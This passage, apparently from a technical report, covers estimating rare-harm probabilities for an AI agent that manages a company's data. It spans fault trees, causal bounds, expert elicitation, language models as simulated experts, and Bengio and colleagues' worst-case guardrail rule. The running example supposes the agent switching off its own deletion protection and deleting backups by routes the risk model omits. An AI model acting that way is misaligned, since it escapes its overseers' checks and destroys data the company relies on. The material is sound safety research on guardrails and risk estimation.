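A causal model may rank fixes correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong. With β at 0.47, about 95% of the risk in the company's tree comes from misread instructions. Reducing the protection's ordinary failure rate from 0.05 to 0.01 would lower the total by only about 4%. Stopping the agent from changing the protection setting would help far more. If β is really 0.1, the total is less than a third as large, but misread instructions still account for about two thirds of it, so that fix should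 still come first.

This reply is partly right, but a ranking can only include branches that somebody drew. An operator could not have learned from a 1975 tree about a pump-seal failure that the tree left out. A ranking also can't show whether an action is below a guardrail's threshold, since that depends on the total. Siu and colleagues themselves reject the view that only the qualitative insights matter, because regulators compare the numerical results with set guidelines. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) find that the method's defects are most notable in the absolute overall risk, and they recommend complementing the method with statistics from experience.

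### Why the model may support only a range

If the company doesn't know how two failures depend on each other, it can still put an upper limit on the probability that both happen, because that probability cannot exceed the probability of the rarer one. A mistaken deletion with reachable backups has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per action, so the probability of a total loss by this route is between 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁶, whatever causes the protection to fail. The upper limit assumes that the protection always fails when such a deletion happens. For General Electric's three subsystems, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 a year, which is 10,000 times General Electric's estimate.

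A single number is even harder to defend when the company plans something it has never done. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its current patients. It now has to treat patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two structural causal models that agree on everything anyone could observe under either treatment in the original patients. Once blood pressure is fixed, the treatments' average scores are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. The old data fit both models equally well, so nobody can tell from them which treatment is better for the new patients.

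Such data can still provide bounds, as the statistician James Robins, the economist Charles Manski and the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed in work published between 1989 and 1999. For the company's plan to give every action the backup credentials, the bounds are

$$P(H, R{=}1) \;\le\; P(H \mid do(R{=}1)) \;\le\; P(H, R{=}1) + P(R{=}0)$$

Here do(R=1) means that the company grants the credentials, rather than that we observe which jobs have them. A tenth of actions would have had them anyway, and in the tree those contribute a total of 10⁻⁷. The other nine tenths have never had them, so their rate of harm with them could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of a total loss per action is therefore between 10⁻⁷ and just over 0.9.

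To narrow this range, the company has to make an assumption about how dangerous the jobs that never had the credentials would be if they had them. The earlier answer of 10⁻⁶ assumed that they would be exactly as dangerous as the jobs that did have them. But the company may have withheld the credentials from its riskiest jobs. If the jobs without credentials could be up to ten times as dangerous as the others, the range is 10⁻⁶ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁶. The company could test its assumption by running some of these jobs on a copy of its servers with the credentials switched on.

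### Dividing a target among the parts

Engineers also use trees in the opposite direction, starting from the largest probability of harm they will accept and dividing it among the parts. In a comment on the NRC's blog post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a retired engineer recalls that a paper he wrote in 1968 contained the "unwelcome news" that designers would have to meet a reliability target for each reactor system. The same paper introduced the diagrams the NRC later called event trees.

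*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides a target this way in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It splits a claim that the probability of harm is below 1 in 20,000 into two claims, each with a limit of 1 in 40,000. If both claims hold and together cover every harm in question, the total is below 1 in 20,000. This is true even when the two kinds of harm have a common cause, because the chance that at least one of them happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Adding the limits therefore avoids the independence problem that affects products.

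But 1 in 40,000 is only a requirement. The arithmetic would be the same even if the actual probability of one kind of harm were 1 in 100. Limits of 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 100,000 would work equally well, and choosing between these divisions requires no evidence about the system. Using the allocated limit as an estimate would mean assuming that the system meets its target.

Dividing a target probability among several parts can make it harder to show that each part stays below its limit. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 20,000 at 95% confidence takes 60,000 trials without harm. If that target is split equally between two parts, each has a limit of 1 in 40,000 and needs 120,000 trials without harm.

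### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

However carefully the company builds its tree, the result is the probability of a total loss if the tree is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. For example, a report might put this probability at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

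Suppose the company thinks its tree has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the tree is flawed, the company falls back on the record, for which Laplace's rule gives 10⁻⁶ per action. The corrected estimate is

$$0.9\times10^{-7} + 0.1\times10^{-6} = 1.9\times10^{-7}$$

This is not quite double the original figure, so the tree's estimate is still useful. The correction matters more when the calculated probability is very small. If the tree had given 10⁻¹², a 1% chance of a flaw would raise the estimate to 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times as high, and almost all of that would come from the possibility of a mistake. Adding another safeguard that lowered the calculated figure to 10⁻¹³ would then barely change the estimate, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

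The probability term for a flawed argument should cover only mistakes the company has not yet identified. The company already knows that a misread instruction might defeat the protection, so that possibility belongs in the tree.

Ord and colleagues applied the correction to particle accelerators. Some people feared that collisions might create a black hole, trigger a collapse of the vacuum, or produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. The main reply was that cosmic rays have long caused collisions at least as energetic without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis used this argument to put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far above the calculated risk.

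The argument did turn out to have a serious gap. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Correcting for this did not raise the estimate: they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

Physicists gave several layers of argument that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would not be dangerous. They argued first that any black hole would decay at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes without causing harm. If that argument failed too, they said, dangerous black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars much faster than astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues praised this structure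 because each argument can still hold if the one before it fails.

They still did not think the argument settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw in the argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stressed that these figures were illustrative, but called it overly bold to assume such a low chance without a substantive argument. They wanted further analysis before the collider ran.

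Their conclusion depends mostly on P(X | ¬A), and they admit that nobody knows how to set it. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the repaired cosmic-ray argument suggests. The company is in a better position because it can fall back on its record, which doesn't depend on the tree.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an argument can generally mean a lower risk just as well as a higher one, but they argue that when the argument yields an extremely low probability, almost any alternative is higher. They also argue that the correction would not forbid harmless actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel. Similarly, adding the same 10⁻⁸ to every action, including reading a harmless file, would not help the company's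 guardrail tell one action from another.

They also apply the correction to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. The weighted average of that estimate and their corrected estimate of one in a million is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

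Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built on it may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. With T, M and C for each of these being in order, and calculation errors assumed independent of the rest:

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

For the company, the theory might be that backups disappear only when a person or program sends a command to delete them, and the model is the path with three factors. If the company gives the theory a 98% chance of being adequate, the model 93% and the calculation 99%, the argument has about a 90% chance of being sound. The 10% used above is an estimate of this kind, for the chance that the argument is unsound.

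Historical error rates can provide a starting point. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the leading ones. This is a lower bound on serious flaws, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. Based on this, Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation reasonable for risk analysts. Other checks found higher rates, with errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and in around 88% of working spreadsheets audited.

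Errors in models and theories are harder to count. In 1954, an American nuclear test known as Castle Bravo released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics but had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating. Famous failures like these show that experts make such mistakes, but not how often. To estimate the rate, the company would need a set of earlier risk analyses chosen without regard to how they turned out.

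The company can get more relevant evidence by testing its tree on events that have already happened. If a tenth of the 20 mistaken deletions reached the backups, the protection should have refused about two requests. If the backup store's log showed 30 refusals instead, the agent would be trying to delete backups by routes the tree leaves out, and a 10% chance of a flaw would be far too low. Two refusals would be mildly reassuring, but they would provide little evidence about the 5% of cases in which the protection is assumed to fail.

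Another test is to have two teams draw the tree separately. Suppose one finds 10 routes to a total loss and the other finds 8, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to find about 40% of the routes that exist. If its 8 routes are 40% of the total, there are about 20 routes, and the teams have found 14 of them and missed 6. The true number missed is probably higher, because a route that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other as well. Ord and colleagues recommend giving the teams different jobs, with one trying to assess the risk objectively, the other trying to demonstrate that the danger is real, and repeated rounds of criticism between them.

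## Asking experts for the number

One figure in the company's causal model, the 5% chance that the deletion protection fails, came from the engineers' judgment rather than from logs. Its trustworthiness depends on whom the company asked and how it worded the question. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for getting such estimates from people in a way that others can check.

### The procedure

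The company starts by choosing people who know different ways the data could be lost, such as an engineer who runs the agent, someone from the storage provider, and someone who investigates data losses at other firms. At least one of them should have no stake in whether the agent keeps its permissions. Everyone gets the same briefing, which includes the agent's current permissions and a diagram of where the copies of the data are.

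The question must have only one reading. "How likely are we to lose everything?" could refer to one action, one exposure or one year. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports a subtler ambiguity. Panels of language models received the briefing from a ransomware study, which listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 by those who do. The panellists were meant to estimate the second figure, but four of the five in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

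Each expert then answers alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the IDEA protocol's four-step question, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. Another widely used protocol is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found some version of it in over half of the clinical trial publications it reviewed. Many studies that ask for a whole distribution use the roulette method, in which the expert divides chips among a row of bins. If each bin covers one power of ten, an expert who puts 2 of 10 chips between one in 10 million and one in a million gives that range a probability of 20%.

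Experts may find relative odds easier to estimate than an absolute probability. The company can ask them how many mistaken deletions of live data they would expect for each total loss. It knows that such deletions happen in 2 of every 100,000 actions, so an answer of 200 implies one total loss in 10 million actions.

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give their answers, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. One expert may learn from the summary that the agent can switch off the deletion protection, and another that there is an off-site copy. But experts may also move towards the group's average without learning anything, so the company should keep the first answers as a record of how much the experts initially disagreed.

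The last step is to combine the answers. The process can be slow. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and the NRC's 1990 study of five reactors used several hundred experts over several years. The company can manage with a handful of people and a few questions, as long as it records the reasons as well as the numbers.

### How the answer sheet changes the answer

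In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1995) gave 137 forensic clinicians descriptions of eight psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. About half answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The others used a scale with more options at the low end, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and a single option for everything above 40%. The average answer was 41% on the first scale and 19% on the second.

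The two groups ranked the patients in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99 between their averages. Both groups called about a third of the patients dangerous. Slovic and Monahan concluded that the clinicians had marked a position on the scale without attaching much meaning to the number printed there. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) later found the same effect with real case summaries. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities did not remove it.

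If the company's form offers only whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. A form with one line for each power of ten avoids that, but it makes very small answers look normal. Slovic and Monahan proposed marking the scale with events whose probabilities people already know. The company could mark its form with the rate of mistaken deletions.

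People also underestimate how much rates differ. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reanalysed eleven datasets in which people had judged how often various causes of death occur. On logarithmic scales, the median slope of judged against true frequency was 0.48, whereas accurate judgements would give a slope of 1. At that slope, people would judge a cause that is a million times as common as another to be only about 760 times as common. The company should not use this slope to correct its experts' answers, though, because according to the study, the distortion in people's judgements of their own relative beliefs has not yet been measured.

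### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

The statistician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. The company could take some of these questions from its log, such as how many of the 40 lesser incidents involved credentials for the backups. For each question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

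Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, compares p with the shares $s_i$ of the N true answers that fell in each interval:

$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The first score, calibration (C), is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly by chance. The second score, information, is higher when the expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if C falls below a chosen cut-off.

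Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For the first, the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives C = 0.83. The second gives narrower ranges and scores twice as high on information, but three true answers fall below those ranges and three above, so C is only 0.002. The first expert's weight is over 200 times the second's, so an expert gains little by giving narrow ranges that often miss the true answer.

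Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, combining the experts' answers with weights based on their performance was more accurate and more informative than weighting everyone equally. Performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies, but this comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. The true answers to the questions of interest seldom become known, so a fairer test has to set the weights on some calibration questions and check the result on the others.

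Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' judgments into a single best guess. The simplest is to average the experts' medians with equal weights. Compared with that method, taking the median of the experts' combined distributions improved predictions by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights. These results support asking experts for ranges even if the company only wants one number. However, none of these tests involved an event that had never happened, and the company cannot write a calibration question about total loss.

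### Averaging three experts

Three experts put the per-action probability of a total loss at $10^{-10}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. The arithmetic mean is the sum of their answers divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, which amounts to averaging the exponents.

| Rule | Probability per action | At least one total loss in the next million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 21% |
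| Geometric mean | 10⁻⁸ | 1% |

The 21% is the average of the experts' own forecasts for a million actions, which are 0.01%, 1% and 63%.

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if each expert holds a different theory and the company gives each theory a probability of one third, as in the earlier committee of theories. It also keeps the estimates for separate causes consistent with the estimate for their total. Suppose one expert gives $10^{-6}$ for a loss through a mistake and $10^{-8}$ for a loss through an attack, and another gives the same two figures the other way round. Both experts then put the total at about $10^{-6}$. Arithmetic averaging gives about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for each cause, which adds up to the agreed total, while geometric averaging gives $10^{-7}$ for each cause, which adds up to a fifth of it.

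The geometric mean is better if the experts are all trying to estimate the same thing and each is as likely to be a hundred times too high as a hundred times too low. Such errors tend to cancel when the exponents are averaged, but the largest overestimate dominates an arithmetic mean. If the third expert had said $10^{-4}$, the arithmetic mean would be a hundred times as high and the geometric mean less than five times as high. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* reports that errors in experts' single-number forecasts have very fat tails in several fields, so an average may never converge, however many experts contribute.

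Very low answers have the opposite effect. If the first expert had said $10^{-13}$, the geometric mean would fall tenfold and the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on human extinction, found some answers of exactly zero and 13 of 161 at or below about 1 in 8 trillion. The analysis left out the zeros, assuming that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". This keeps the geometric mean above zero but discards the answers of the most confident forecasters.

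The company should therefore find out why its experts disagree before it chooses how to combine their estimates. If one expert thinks the agent can switch off the deletion protection and the others think it cannot, they hold different theories, and someone can check the agent's permissions. If all three accept the same tree and differ only in their guesses for one factor, the geometric mean of those guesses is reasonable. If the reason stays unclear, the company should use the arithmetic mean for a guardrail, because the theory with the highest risk might be true.

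### Checking the answers against the record

If an expert puts the risk of total loss at $10^{-4}$ per action, the company should have had about 100 total losses in its million actions. It has had none, and the chance of having none at that rate is about 4 in $10^{44}$. The expert may have meant the risk per year, or may have counted losses from which the company could recover. The expert may also know that something about the servers has just changed. The company should ask which explanation is right before it discards the estimate.

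The clean log does not rule out any of the other three answers, since it has a 37% chance of occurring at $10^{-6}$ and more than a 99% chance at the two lower rates. If the experts answered without seeing the log, it can still change how much weight each answer gets. With a prior of one third on each answer, the posteriors are 16% for $10^{-6}$ and 42% for each of the lower rates, and the arithmetic mean falls from 3.4 to 1.6 in 10 million. If the experts had already taken the log into account, this update would count it twice, which is a reason to leave the absence of losses out of their first briefing.

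A very low answer needs a different check, against each way the loss could happen. In the company's tree, mistaken deletions in jobs that can reach the backups have a probability of 2 in a million per action. For the total risk to be $10^{-10}$, the deletion protection could fail in at most one in 20,000 such cases, and attacks, faulty synchronisation jobs and unpaid bills would together have to be at least as rare as the expert's total. An expert who has not considered these other causes has given the probability of a loss from only one cause. A very low answer is also subject to the correction that Ord and colleagues propose for a possible flaw in the argument.

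### Forecasts of events without precedent

The company's three experts could talk for months and still disagree. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people with opposing views on disasters could persuade each other. The tournament, described in the institute's report *Forecasting Existential Risks*, brought together 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates.

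| Group | Median probability of human extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates | 5% | 2% |

In a follow-up survey, the institute gave graduates from the same sample some examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages. Their answers were about a million times lower. This difference is far larger than the gap between specialists and superforecasters. Nobody can say which format produced more accurate answers.

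Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people look for confirming evidence when no result is likely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

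Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss reciprocal scoring, a partial substitute that rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to consider other people's evidence, but forecasters who all make the same mistake will still score well.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on those questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate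 than individuals' forecasts.

Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events that did not occur. On such questions, a forecast of zero gets the best score. For example, the squared error, a common score, is 0.0001 for a 1% forecast and 0 for a 0% forecast. Ranking experts by these questions therefore rewards forecasts of zero, which estimates for never-observed harms have to avoid.

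The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. In November 2025, the institute introduced a standing panel of AI experts, which should show whether forecasters who do well over a few years differ from others in their views on long-run risks.

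### What causal knowledge can add

The tournament's results support the main objection to asking experts. An engineer who predicts failed restore drills well has shown knowledge of restore drills, but nobody has ever been able to check a forecast of total loss at this company. Cooke's weights do not solve this problem, because they identify people who know the limits of their knowledge on ordinary questions. Relying on the weights for extraordinary questions means assuming that the same people know their limits there too.

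Defenders of expert judgement reply that experts know how things work, which cannot be learned from a count of zero. A log with no losses looks the same whether the last copy is off site or on the same shelf as the others, but an engineer can tell which is riskier. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that there is often no alternative. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials, and a decision-maker has to work with experts' qualitative judgements whenever doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to listen to experts, but it does not make a figure such as $10^{-8}$ accurate.

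Causal knowledge helps most when it leads to a testable prediction. If the expert who says $10^{-6}$ is thinking of mistaken deletions, the protection must fail in about half of them. An estimate of $10^{-10}$ implies that it fails less than once in 20,000. The company can reproduce ten of the mistaken deletions on a copy of its servers, with the backup credentials switched on. If the protection fails half the time, the chance that all ten requests to delete the backups are refused is only about one in a thousand. The company could settle most of a 10,000-fold disagreement in an afternoon, although the test would not cover attacks or unpaid bills. It should therefore ask experts about the factors in a fault tree before it asks them for the total.

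### Language models as panellists

A company without access to several experts might ask a language model to simulate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains that experts are scarce and expensive, and that few know both a field of risk and how AI systems are developed. Some participants objected that the method is new and lacks empirical support.

Lorenz and Fritz have made the most detailed attempt to supply that support. They had a model play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and give an estimate with reasons in each role. Their first test used three benchmarks, sets of hacking tasks on which researchers had measured the success rates of various AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The table gives the results for two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and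 Claude Opus 4.1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error of the panels, percentage points | Error from using the other agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The panellists' estimates of success rates are good, but an error of 5 percentage points is 50,000 times as large as a probability of one in a million. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

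Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, experts estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI. Two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0. In another, on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Across the studies, the models stayed close to the human experts on questions near known baselines and diverged more on questions far from them, such as a company's estimate of a harm that has never happened would be.

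*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated and human experts on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but they varied less from one expert to another. Unlike the human estimates, they did not always rise with the AI's capability, although the humans may have been consistent partly because they saw all the capability levels together.

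The wording of a question also affects language models' estimates. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), an irrelevant high or low number in the question shifted the estimates of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, by 3.3 percentage points on a scale of 100 and by 0.9 on a scale of 13. These sizes are rough because each condition had only four trials, but even a shift of 0.9 points would be much larger than any probability the company cares about.

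### Whether a model's answer is a second opinion

A language model's estimate partly reflects human opinion, because the model learned from what people wrote, including their risk assessments. Lorenz and Fritz could rule out direct copying for the two cybersecurity studies, which came out after the models' training data ended, but not for the ice-sheet study. Even without copying, the models were probably trained on many of the same reports the human experts had read. If those reports omit a route to total loss, both sets of estimates will omit it too, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm them.

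The members of a simulated panel are not independent of each other either. On the ransomware questions, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw a summary of each other's answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. If the errors of five estimates have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the error no more than averaging about 1.1 independent estimates would.

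The company should therefore count a panel drawn from one model as a single expert, and expect models from different developers to share some mistakes. A simulated panel is still useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them, and for repeating an estimate when the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made after 2018 to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The company could rerun its panel with the off-site copy removed from the briefing. If the estimate stays the same, it probably reflects general opinion about backups rather than the information in the briefing.

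## Acting on the estimate in an AI system

The company's estimates of the probability of a total loss per action now range from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million. The company cannot wait for this range to narrow, because each time the agent proposes an action, the guardrail has to allow it, block it or pass it to a person.

### Three rules and one new tool

Suppose the agent plans to run a tool it has never used. The tool looks for duplicate files across the live servers and the backup store and deletes the spares. On theory A, it leaves the backups alone, and the probability of a total loss is one in a million. On theory B, it treats the live data and the backups as duplicates and has a 20% chance of destroying both before anyone stops it. The company gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01. Nothing in the log involves the tool, so these posteriors are the same as the priors.

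An averaging rule blocks the action if the posterior average probability of harm exceeds a threshold. If a theory with 99% of the posterior weight gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a theory with the other 1% gives 0.2, the average is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.002. A worst-case rule blocks the action if the probability of harm exceeds the threshold under any sufficiently plausible theory, which requires a cut-off, α, for what counts as plausible. Under a familiarity rule, the system acts only if the action resembles earlier ones that a trusted person approved, and otherwise abstains or asks for help. This rule doesn't use a probability of harm.

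| Rule | Figure compared with the threshold | Verdict at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.002 | run |
| Worst case, α = 0.005 | 0.2 | block |
| Worst case, α = 0.05 | 0.000001 | run |
| Familiarity | none | ask a person |

The average is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, but it doesn't show how much the theories differ. If the probability of harm were 0.002 under every theory, running the tool 100 times would carry an 18% chance of at least one total loss. With A and B, the chance is only about 1%, because B is either true for all the runs or false for all of them. If the agent tries 100 unrelated new tools, each with its own 1% chance of being as dangerous as on theory B, the chance is 18% again, but a guardrail that checks the tools one at a time would approve all of them.

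The worst-case rule has the opposite fault. As long as B counts as plausible, the verdict is the same whether B's probability is 1% or 60%. Once that probability falls below the cut-off for plausibility, B has no effect on the verdict.

### How the cut-off selects theories

Bengio and colleagues worked out the worst-case rule in their 2024 paper. They rank the theories by posterior probability. The theory in position n counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for all theories down to and including that position:

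$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D)$$

With α = 1, only the top theory qualifies, and as α decreases, more theories qualify. For theory B, the total is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, so B qualifies if α is at most 0.01, which is why the verdict in the table changes between α = 0.005 and α = 0.05.

Write τ* for the true theory, x for the context and proposed action, and $S_\alpha$ for the set of plausible theories. The paper proves that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

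$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

The true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability under any of the plausible theories. This bound holds simultaneously for every action and at every point in time. It doesn't require exchangeable data, so it still holds after a change of model or permissions, as long as one of the theories describes that change correctly.

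### Why the bound holds

The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which rises when the data count against the truth. If z is the next observation, the expected new value is

$$\sum_z P(z \mid \tau^*)\,\frac{\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(z \mid \tau)}{P(\tau^* \mid D)\,P(z \mid \tau^*)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{P(\tau^* \mid D)}$$

The fraction is the new inverse posterior by Bayes's formula, and the factor in front is the probability that the true theory produces z. The two copies of $P(z \mid \tau^*)$ cancel, and the rest of the numerator adds up to at most 1, so the inverse posterior doesn't rise on average.

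The earlier example of the locked and fragile backup stores illustrates this. Suppose the store is fragile. The fragile theory starts with a posterior of 0.5, whose inverse is 2. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 exposures pass without a loss, which lowers the posterior to 0.27 and raises the inverse to 3.7. There is a 63% chance of at least one loss, which proves the store fragile and lowers the inverse to 1. The average inverse is 0.37 × 3.7 + 0.63 × 1 = 2, the same as at the start.

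By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in k chance of ever growing to k times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the posterior never falls that low, it stays above α. The true theory then remains in the plausible set, because the total on the right of the cut-off formula cannot exceed 1, and so the highest probability of harm in the set is at least the true probability.

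### What the conditions demand

For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05. With α = 0.005, the guarantee applies only if the true theory's prior is above 0.1. If B is the true theory, with a prior of 0.01, α has to be below 0.0005. With α = 0.05, the guarantee could never apply, because the prior would have to exceed 1. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so the company has to choose α by deciding how improbable a theory it is still willing to take seriously.

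That choice also depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Suppose an engineer splits B into ten variants, one for each bug that could make the tool delete everything, and gives each a probability of 0.001. With α = 0.005, none of them counts as plausible any more, and the worst case drops from 0.2 to one in a million. The average stays at 0.002. The theorem still holds, because each variant has a smaller prior and so needs a smaller α, but a company that fixed α in advance would not notice the change.

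The true theory also has to be on the list, or the posterior may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by the same margin. The posterior alternates forever between the two theories, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

If the data are independent draws from one unchanging source, a simpler version of the rule needs no α. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, then uses that theory's probability of harm. For the new tool, that theory is B, with a product of 0.01 × 0.2, and it would remain B until B's posterior probability fell to about 5 in a million. The simpler rule gives a valid bound after enough draws, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

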